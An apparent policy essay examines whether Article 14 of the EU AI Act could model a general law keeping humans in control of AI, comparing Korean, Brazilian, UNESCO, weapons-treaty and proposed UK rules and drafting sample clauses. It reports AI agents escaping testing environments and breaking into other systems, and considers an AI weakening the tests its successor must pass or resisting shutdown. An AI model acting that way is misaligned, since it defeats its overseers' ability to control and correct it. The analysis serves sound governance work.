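Even loyal AI might not be enough to keep humans in control of AI as a whole. In a discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the original paper's authors imagines several local governments in an arms race, each with its own AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might invent cleverer ways to threaten each other. The author is unsure which would happen, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at the same time.

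Jedlička (2026) makes a different complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finding it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues count the feedback that speeds the process up but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as organized resistance. Jedlička still thinks the conflict over AI's expected arrival could itself be among the biggest disruptions. The AI Act is arguably an example of the missing feedback, since legislators saw a risk and responded to it.

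Others rely on ordinary politics. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a kind of corporation for AI agents. It accepts that such corporations might come to control much of the economy, but argues that humans will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections can survive as a formality while officials depend on AI to tell them what the options are.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes permanent disempowerment from everyday delegation, dependence on AI and temporary loss of control. Permanent disempowerment also requires that people have no realistic way of ever regaining their influence.

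That standard is hard to meet, so the most alarming version of the argument is hard to prove in advance. The argument against treating Article 14 as a rule of collective control depends on a much weaker claim, that many sensible, lawful, well-supervised decisions can together produce a result nobody chose. This is already true of the 500 employers.

### Would Article 14 forbid a voluntary handover?

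In most of these scenarios, people give decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better. Article 14 would put a few conditions on doing so.

In the European Commission's consolidated text, Article 14 requires overseers to be "natural persons", so a company cannot leave oversight to an AI alone, however good the AI is.

It could get fairly close, however. The Act sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee, and it allows overseers to use software. Suppose a hospital group has 200 high-risk systems, a monitoring AI that watches all of them, and one engineer who reads its alerts. Under Article 14, providers should supply tools that help people monitor and interpret their systems, so using a monitoring AI is not a problem in itself. But the engineer won't hear about anything it misses. If the engineer cannot check any of the 200 systems without it, the monitoring AI would do most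 of the overseeing while the engineer is nominally responsible, and it is hard to say that a natural person is effectively overseeing the systems.

Article 14 does not require overseers to use their powers. A bank's overseers could go ten years without overriding a loan decision, and this might be lawful if the system worked well and they could have intervened. If handing decisions to an AI system goes smoothly and makes money, the deployer also has no reason to suspend the system.

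Article 14 reserves no role for people outside the high-risk uses. Annex III does not list software that drafts a ministry's legislation or recommends a central bank's interest rate. Other laws fill a little of this gap. German law, for example, requires the managing director of a limited company to be a natural person, though that person can sign whatever the AI proposes. The Meroni rule would probably stop an EU institution from formally delegating its discretion to a machine.

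Article 14 would therefore regulate a voluntary handover in the listed areas without forbidding it. It would also make the handover somewhat easier to undo, since each system would have an off switch and someone who knew how to use it. But if all 500 employers had to stop using their ranking tool in the same week, they would need recruiters who could assess CVs without it, and there might be few of them by then.

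### What the Act leaves out

The exclusions matter more for AI as a whole than for hiring tools, because several of them cover the areas where losing control would be most dangerous.

| Area | What falls outside | Where the exclusion ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military, defence and national security | AI used exclusively for these purposes, including by private contractors | The Act applies if someone also uses the system for civilian purposes or policing |
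| Scientific research | Systems and models that exist solely for research | It does not cover a product for general use |
| Work before release | Research, development and testing before a model or system reaches the market | Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt |
| Uses that are not high-risk | All of Article 14's duties | The Act's bans and transparency duties can still apply |
| AI that helps a laboratory build AI | Article 14, because no high-risk category covers this use | Duties for the most capable models may apply |

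The military exclusion reflects both the limits of EU power and the legislators' view that international law was a better place for rules on weapons. A general requirement of human control that excluded armies would leave a very large gap.

The exemption for research was a more deliberate choice. Legislators did not want to burden universities or companies that were still experimenting. This seems reasonable for most AI, since a hiring tool, for example, can't reject anyone until somebody uses it. But a very capable model might do damage before its release, for example by getting out of the laboratory, so the date of sale is a rather arbitrary point at which to start requiring human oversight of such a model.

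AI that builds AI is the hardest case, and it worried the AI Security Institute's directors. If a company lets one model design and train the next, the work happens inside the company and affects no job applicant or patient, so nothing in Annex III applies. Outsiders may not know about it. The European Commission has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI companies to report violations, but there is no violation to report unless the rules cover what the company is doing.

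### Where the Act does address loss of control

The Act's rules for general-purpose models come much closer to addressing the fear about AI as a whole. They impose extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". These are risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely, including through negative effects on "society as a whole". The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations.

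Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must evaluate it, which includes attacking it to find its weaknesses. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article does not mention human control, but recital 110 lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks that need attention. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

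The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. It is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The code lists four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. One is loss of control, which it describes as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

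Signatories also promise not to continue developing, selling or using a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment is stronger than anything in Article 14 because it can require a company to stop work before there is a product. But the company decides what counts as acceptable, subject to the AI Office's review.

The Commission can demand information about these models, evaluate them itself, require a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model across the EU. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* contains the procedural rules, in force since 10 August 2026, for how companies must give access to their models and how proceedings that may end in a fine should run.

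Sixty independent experts advise the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, they held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about self-improving AI and incidents in which developers lost control of models. The office is small for its job, with 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety before the new powers took effect, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

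### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The first serious test of these rules may come within weeks. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their testing environments and broke into other organizations' systems. In October, the Euronews article *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was looking into both companies.

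The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews report. The Commission also asked whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

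*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January. As of 6 December, the Commission had said only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The companies' best defense is probably the research exemption, because the incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping from a test. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not police the testing phase as such, but said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the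 Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading fits the wording of Article 2 better, though the comparison is appealing. The exemption depends on whether the model is on the market yet, and an escaped agent is not on the market in any ordinary sense. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission either, because the Act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data.

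Two other sources give the Commission some support. A recital states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and the Commission's own guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main training run. Both can help to interpret the exemption, but they cannot remove it.

A narrower theory may work better. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter say that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A company that sells a model must have properly assessed the model's systemic risks, and an escape during testing is evidence of how well it did so. The Commission could then punish a bad assessment of a model on the market without claiming authority over the test. This theory would not cover a model that the company only uses internally, which is the situation that people worried about self-improving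 AI have most reason to fear.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said when announcing the requests in Dublin that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Her wording is close to how supporters of a general requirement of human control would state it. But the legal rules the Commission is enforcing are those on systemic risk, and her speech does not turn them or Article 14 into a broader duty.

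### Are the systemic-risk rules a better precedent?

For someone who fears that a powerful AI will resist being switched off, the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models are a better precedent than Article 14. They apply to a model in every product that contains it, and a public authority can take that model off the market throughout the EU. This is closer to collective control than anything an overseer can do under Article 14. A campaigner could also cite recital 110 and the code of practice as evidence that EU institutions already treat loss of control as a danger to society.

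Article 14 legally requires that natural persons be able to oversee and stop a system. Article 55 is weaker because it only requires companies to assess and reduce risks, and the related language on control appears in a recital and a voluntary code. A company could in principle argue that it had reduced the risk enough by training the model to behave well, without keeping a person in charge of it.

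Neither set of rules offers much protection against a gradual handover. The code mentions risks to democratic processes and from concentrated power, so a provider might have to consider some of the wider effects of its model. But the provider of one model can hardly assess, let alone prevent, the combined effect of thousands of companies and ministries each deciding to rely on AI a little more. No authority under the Act is responsible for checking whether those organisations could still manage without AI.

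## Article 14 as a model for a general human control law

Legislators who want to fill these gaps can use Article 14 as a drafting model and change whatever doesn't suit them. Some countries have already borrowed from it, and other governments and organizations have written similar rules without drawing on it.

### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI Framework Act took full effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's high-risk rules are due to start. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes it as related to the EU Act but less stringent. The ministry in charge wanted to legislate quickly, and citizens' groups were pressing for EU-style protection. The term "high-impact AI", the Korean counterpart of high-risk AI, came from a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025.

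The Korean oversight clause is much shorter than Article 14. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025), companies must ensure "human management and supervision of high-impact AI". The clause does not mention an override, a stop button or automation bias.

Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* summarizes the ministry's detailed draft rules from September 2025. Under these rules, a company must define when and how people can intervene, install ways to interrupt the system and roll it back, and train its staff. It must also publish the name and contact details of a responsible manager. The rollback requirement goes further than Article 14, which requires only that a system can halt safely.

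The Korean Act regulates a single category of "AI business operator", whereas the EU Act separates providers from deployers. Under the draft Korean rules, a company that uses a system may count as having met its duties if the developer has met them and the company hasn't substantially changed the system. This makes sense for records of training data but little sense for supervision, because a software developer can't supervise a supermarket's hiring on its behalf.

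Park also criticizes the Act for mostly protecting "users", who may include an employer that bought a hiring tool, and doing much less for the applicants the tool rejects. Park points out that AI affects people whether or not they are party to a contract. A presidential council has since called for amendments.

Enforcement is light for now. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), though the ministry can also order a company to suspend a service. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, reports that the ministry is generally deferring fines and investigations for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as a death.

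A separate article covers models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of these models may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and protect users. Korea has therefore copied both the EU's oversight duty and its division between risky uses and capable models.

Brazil's AI bill, as introduced in 2023, repeated the five abilities in Article 14(4) almost item by item, including the one on automation bias. It also proposed a right to human involvement for people affected by an AI system, which Article 14 lacks. The Senate has approved a revised version, and the Chamber of Deputies is still considering it.

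### Rules that owe little to Article 14

UNESCO's member states adopted their Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. Experts had begun drafting it the year before, so the main ideas predate the Commission's proposal. It isn't binding, but it is broader than Article 14 in two ways. It defines human oversight to include oversight by the public as well as by individuals. It also allows people to hand some control to AI because AI works better, provided that humans make that choice and that AI does not, as a rule, make life-and-death decisions.

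Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, traces the idea of human oversight to the GDPR and to the 2019 AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The AI Act's drafters therefore adopted an existing idea, and a country that requires human oversight today has not necessarily copied the EU.

The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it. Its negotiators worked alongside the EU's, but its oversight article has little of Article 14's content. That article requires states to have adequate oversight suited to the context and risk, and lets them decide who oversees what. Another article is more relevant to collective control because it requires states to consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban.

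| Text | Debt to Article 14 | Furthest level of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea's AI Framework Act | Borrows the structure, with a much shorter clause | System |
| Brazil's bill | Borrowed the list of abilities | System, plus single decisions |
| OECD principles | Earlier | System |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Largely independent | Gestures at collective control, without binding force |
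| Council of Europe convention | Negotiated in parallel | States must consider bans on some uses |

None of these texts gives an institution the power to halt AI as a whole. Those that borrow most from Article 14 also focus most narrowly on individual systems and decisions, as one would expect if borrowing its wording also means borrowing its structure.

### Human control over weapons

An older attempt to write human control into law concerns weapons, which the AI Act excludes. According to the Digital Watch Observatory's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. Around the same time, a British disarmament group made "meaningful human control" the campaigners' slogan. It meant decision-level control, over individual attacks. The US military preferred to require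 appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which allowed machines more autonomy.

The talks moved slowly because decisions require consensus. The Japan Times (2021) reported that a review conference ended that year without progress after Japan, the United States and others blocked steps towards binding rules. In 2023 the parties told an expert group to draft "elements" of an agreement but did not decide whether it would be binding.

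The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It defines lethal autonomous weapons as ones that can select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, so control consists mainly of limits that people set beforehand on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and cannot mean approving each shot. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, and either people must be able to deactivate it in time or it must be able to disable itself.

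The draft also covers training, understandable interfaces and automation bias, so it overlaps a good deal with Article 14. But Article 14 has no real equivalent to the draft's limits on scale or its rule against a system rewriting its own mission. These are a form of anticipatory oversight and suit AI agents rather well.

The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair lists a requirement of control and human judgment among its achievements. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia agreed that human control matters but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes.

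Before the adoption, Turkey stated more bluntly that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control", according to a United Nations transcript. Turkey endorsed human control in the same speech, so a state can evidently support the principle while denying that it creates new obligations.

In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) identifies a different weakness in the July draft. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it had lost a provision limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. For the ICRC, then, some uses need a prohibition as well as human control.

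The latest Geneva talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November 2026. Nearly 100 countries wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the United States and others refused, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The parties agreed only to begin drafting an instrument, which Switzerland's foreign ministry called a significant step and campaigners called the lowest common denominator. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), it is still undecided whether any future measures will be binding.

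Thirteen years of talks show that human control can become an international norm without Article 14, but also that states may commit to little when they agree on the phrase.

### The Manchester Compact and Microsoft's code

Nine days after the Geneva conference, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree on a "core principle: humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. The last three concern openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI is a force for good.

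The first guardrail is that AI does what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". The second half is close to Article 14, which enables overseers to monitor for anomalies and to step in with an override or a stop button. The first half has no counterpart there, because the article concerns what overseers can do about a system more than whether the system does what people want.

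The guardrail is also narrower than the principle. It is a safety measure that lets humans step in when something goes wrong, whereas humans who "always" retain control have it even when AI is working well. The European Parliament's committee narrowed its own draft in much the same way in 2020.

The guardrail does not define "we". Under Article 14, the deployer assigns a natural person to oversee the system. In the Compact, "we" could mean the developer's staff, a regulator or the public, and each reading would produce a very different law. Burnham said he wants human control "at every level" of AI development, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That would include the laboratories, where Article 14 mostly does not apply.

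Burnham hopes that leaders will sign the Compact at a summit in November 2027, and the AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before then. But President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and a Compact without the United States would leave out the country where several of the leading AI companies are based.

Companies can also write such rules for themselves. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, published by THE Journal in September 2026, describes a draft code for Microsoft's own models that ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This usefully adds to Article 14, because a stop button does little if the system tries to avoid it. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a company can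 rewrite its own code at any time.

### What to keep, drop and add

Smuha calls the AI Act "a product safety legislation at heart" in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. Anyone drafting a general human control law therefore has to separate the oversight rules that would work for any AI from those that assume a product with one use and one customer.

| Part of the EU rules | In a general law | Reason |
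| --- | --- | --- |
| Override | Keep | Any system can produce an output that someone needs to reverse |
| Stop in a safe state | Keep, and extend to copies and other systems it has started | Stopping one agent may leave its helpers running |
| Competence, training and authority | Keep | Nobody can control a system they don't understand or may not touch |
| "Effectively" | Keep, with a required test | Without a test, a stop button and a training certificate may be enough |
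| Intended purpose | Drop | A general agent may do a different job every hour |
| One deployer who assigns the overseers | Drop | Several companies' agents may work together, and a laboratory may use a model it never sells |
| Measures proportionate to one use | Supplement | 500 modest uses can add up to a large effect |

The law would then need several things that Article 14 does not contain, starting with a statement of who holds the duty. Korea's experience suggests assigning separate duties to whoever builds a system and whoever runs it, even if one company does both. Collective control also needs a public body with its own duties, since no company can be responsible for how much a country relies on AI.

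A general law also needs criteria for which systems it covers, in place of the Act's list of high-risk uses. One could be autonomy, meaning how long a system acts before a person looks at its work. Others could be the system's capability, the harm it could do, and the number of organizations that depend on it. A model that runs a laboratory's experiments for a week might meet most of these criteria, while a spam filter would meet none.

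To keep the use of AI reversible, a general law would have to require some organizations to keep the staff, records and skills they need to work without AI for a while. Otherwise, switching AI off would be too disruptive for anyone to do it.

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, and verification would give inspectors a way to check this. Planted errors and surprise shutdown drills would give some evidence of whether the overseer can catch mistakes and stop the system.

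Finally, the law has to specify what nobody may delegate to AI at all. Article 14 contains almost nothing on this. UNESCO's remarks on life-and-death decisions and the weapons draft's rule about missions are better starting points.

### A clause for single decisions

A sample clause for decision-level control might read:

> A person seriously affected by an AI system's output may have the decision reviewed within two weeks by a natural person who has the information, time and authority to change it. This applies whenever the output was decisive in practice, even if a person formally made the decision.

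The two-week limit comes from the Platform Work Directive, and the second sentence follows the SCHUFA judgment. Complying with the clause takes fairly little staff time in the case of the supermarket's hiring tool. The tool ranks 600 applicants for 20 jobs, so 580 are rejected. If one in ten of them asks for a review and each review takes 15 minutes, the recruiter spends 14.5 hours on reviews. Reading all 600 applications for five minutes each would take 50 hours.

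Applicants would have a real chance of getting a wrong decision corrected, if the supermarket finishes the review before it fills the job. But the recruiter might still miss that the tool penalizes people with career gaps, because those people may not complain.

Now suppose the supermarket also runs 300 AI agents that order stock, negotiate prices and choose suppliers. If each takes 200 actions a day, together they take 60,000, hardly any of which seriously affects a person. A self-employed cheesemaker who loses a contract could ask for a review, but the clause would do nothing about a gradual shift towards fewer and larger suppliers.

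A right to request a review would be useless for controlling an AI that designs and trains its successor. Such an AI may make thousands of important choices before the new model affects anyone, so nobody could request a review of them.

### A clause for whole systems

For system-level control, legislators could write:

> This rule applies to any AI system that acts without human approval of each step, or whose output people rely on for serious decisions. Nobody may operate such a system unless regular tests show that natural persons under the operator's authority can notice serious failures, override the system and stop it. They must also be able to stop any copies or other systems it has started. The system must have a natural person's approval to change its own goals, limits or monitoring, or to set those of a system it helps to build.

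The clause mentions reliance so that it covers the hiring tool. A recruiter approves the final shortlist, so a clause limited to autonomous systems would not cover the tool. For this tool, the clause is essentially Article 14 with a compulsory test, which might well show that the recruiter needs more time.

The 300 purchasing agents are harder to stop safely. If one button stops them all at three in the morning, the shops may have no milk by noon. A sensible safe state would let existing orders stand, block new ones and give the staff a list of what is missing. The clause also leaves a gap when the agents bargain with a supplier's agents. Each company can stop its own agents, but a harmful pattern in how the two sets of agents interact may not look like a failure to either company.

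The clause is most demanding when an AI trains its successor. It applies inside the laboratory because it covers operating a system, even one that is never sold. The laboratory would have to show that its staff could notice if the AI were, for example, weakening the tests that the next model must pass. The AI Security Institute suggests in its letter that this could become very difficult as models improve. If the laboratory couldn't show this, it would have to keep people in charge of the work or stop it.

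Even so, every laboratory that passed the test could carry on. None of them could stop the others, and no public body would have to decide whether all of them together were going too fast.

### A clause for AI as a whole

A clause for collective control has to give powers to institutions:

> Nobody may train a model above a level set by the legislature, or let AI direct such training, without a license from a public authority that can inspect the work and halt it. Public bodies and operators of essential services must show every two years that they could maintain a basic service for 30 days without AI. The legislature may suspend all licenses at once.

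This clause would not cover the hiring tool. Legislators could make large employers practice hiring without AI too, but the benefit probably would not justify the expense. The purchasing agents might fall under the 30-day rule if the law treated food distribution as an essential service. A drill would quickly show whether anyone at the supermarket could still place an order by telephone.

The clause is meant for an AI that trains its successor. The laboratory would need permission before it began training, and inspectors could stop the run. But nobody knows exactly how capable a model will be until its training is finished, so the legislature would probably set the threshold by the amount of computing instead, as the EU and Korea do. Developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computing, so any fixed threshold would soon be out of date.

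| | Hiring tool | 300 purchasing agents | AI that trains its successor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision clause | Helps applicants who ask | Helps a few suppliers | No effect |
| System clause | Article 14 with a test | Works inside one company | Strict, but each laboratory decides for itself whether to stop |
| Collective clause | No effect | Keeps a fallback alive | Can halt it within one jurisdiction |

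Article 14 provides much of the system clause, a little of the decision clause, and almost none of the collective clause. A licensing system, such as the one for nuclear plants, would be a better model for the collective clause.

### Objections and replies

Critics of a general law would first object to its breadth. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, an American technology think tank, objects to the Korean Act's broad definitions and blunt triggers, and argues that the Act's rules should cover only AI systems that create new governance challenges. Park similarly argues that one set of rules for every sector tends to duplicate existing law, because AI's harms are hard to separate from the older harms in each field.

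This is a good argument against applying all of Article 14's requirements to all AI. It is weaker against the sample clauses, which leave out most software. ITIF's test would also exclude too much, since unfair hiring is not a novel problem but a hiring tool can still make it worse. Park's point about duplication is harder to answer, and a legislator should probably let a hospital or an airline satisfy the system clause by following its existing safety rules.

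Another objection is that human control can do harm even when compliance costs little. A reviewer may overturn good decisions, and a license that arrives six months late may delay a useful medicine by as long. Supporters can reply that a power to stop AI is useful even if people rarely use it, and that delays are usually temporary, while a loss of control could be permanent. This reply has some force for a model that builds its own successor. But patients may die during a temporary delay, and the reply does little to justify a human veto over an ordinary diagnostic tool.

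A country may also worry that it will restrict its own companies while foreign competitors move ahead. This matters less for the decision and system clauses, because a government can apply them to anyone who does business in its territory. The objection is nearly decisive for the collective clause, because if one country halts training within its borders, a laboratory elsewhere can continue. That clause would need the agreement of at least the states with the leading laboratories. The weapons talks are not an encouraging precedent, and the United States has resisted binding rules there too.

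The most troubling objection is that human control could mean control by very few people. An authority that can halt every advanced model can also exempt its friends, or shut down everyone's AI except the government's. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". A president with sole control over AI would satisfy a law that required only human control.

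Leaving AI unregulated would not avoid this problem, because the owners of a few companies would then hold the power. But a badly written law could make it worse by adding the force of the state. Laux's argument for institutionalized distrust applies to regulators as much as to overseers. Separate bodies should set the limits and grant the licenses, courts should be able to review refusals, and the government's own models should need licenses too. Military AI would be the hardest to include, but exempting it would leave the strongest systems with the people most able to misuse them.
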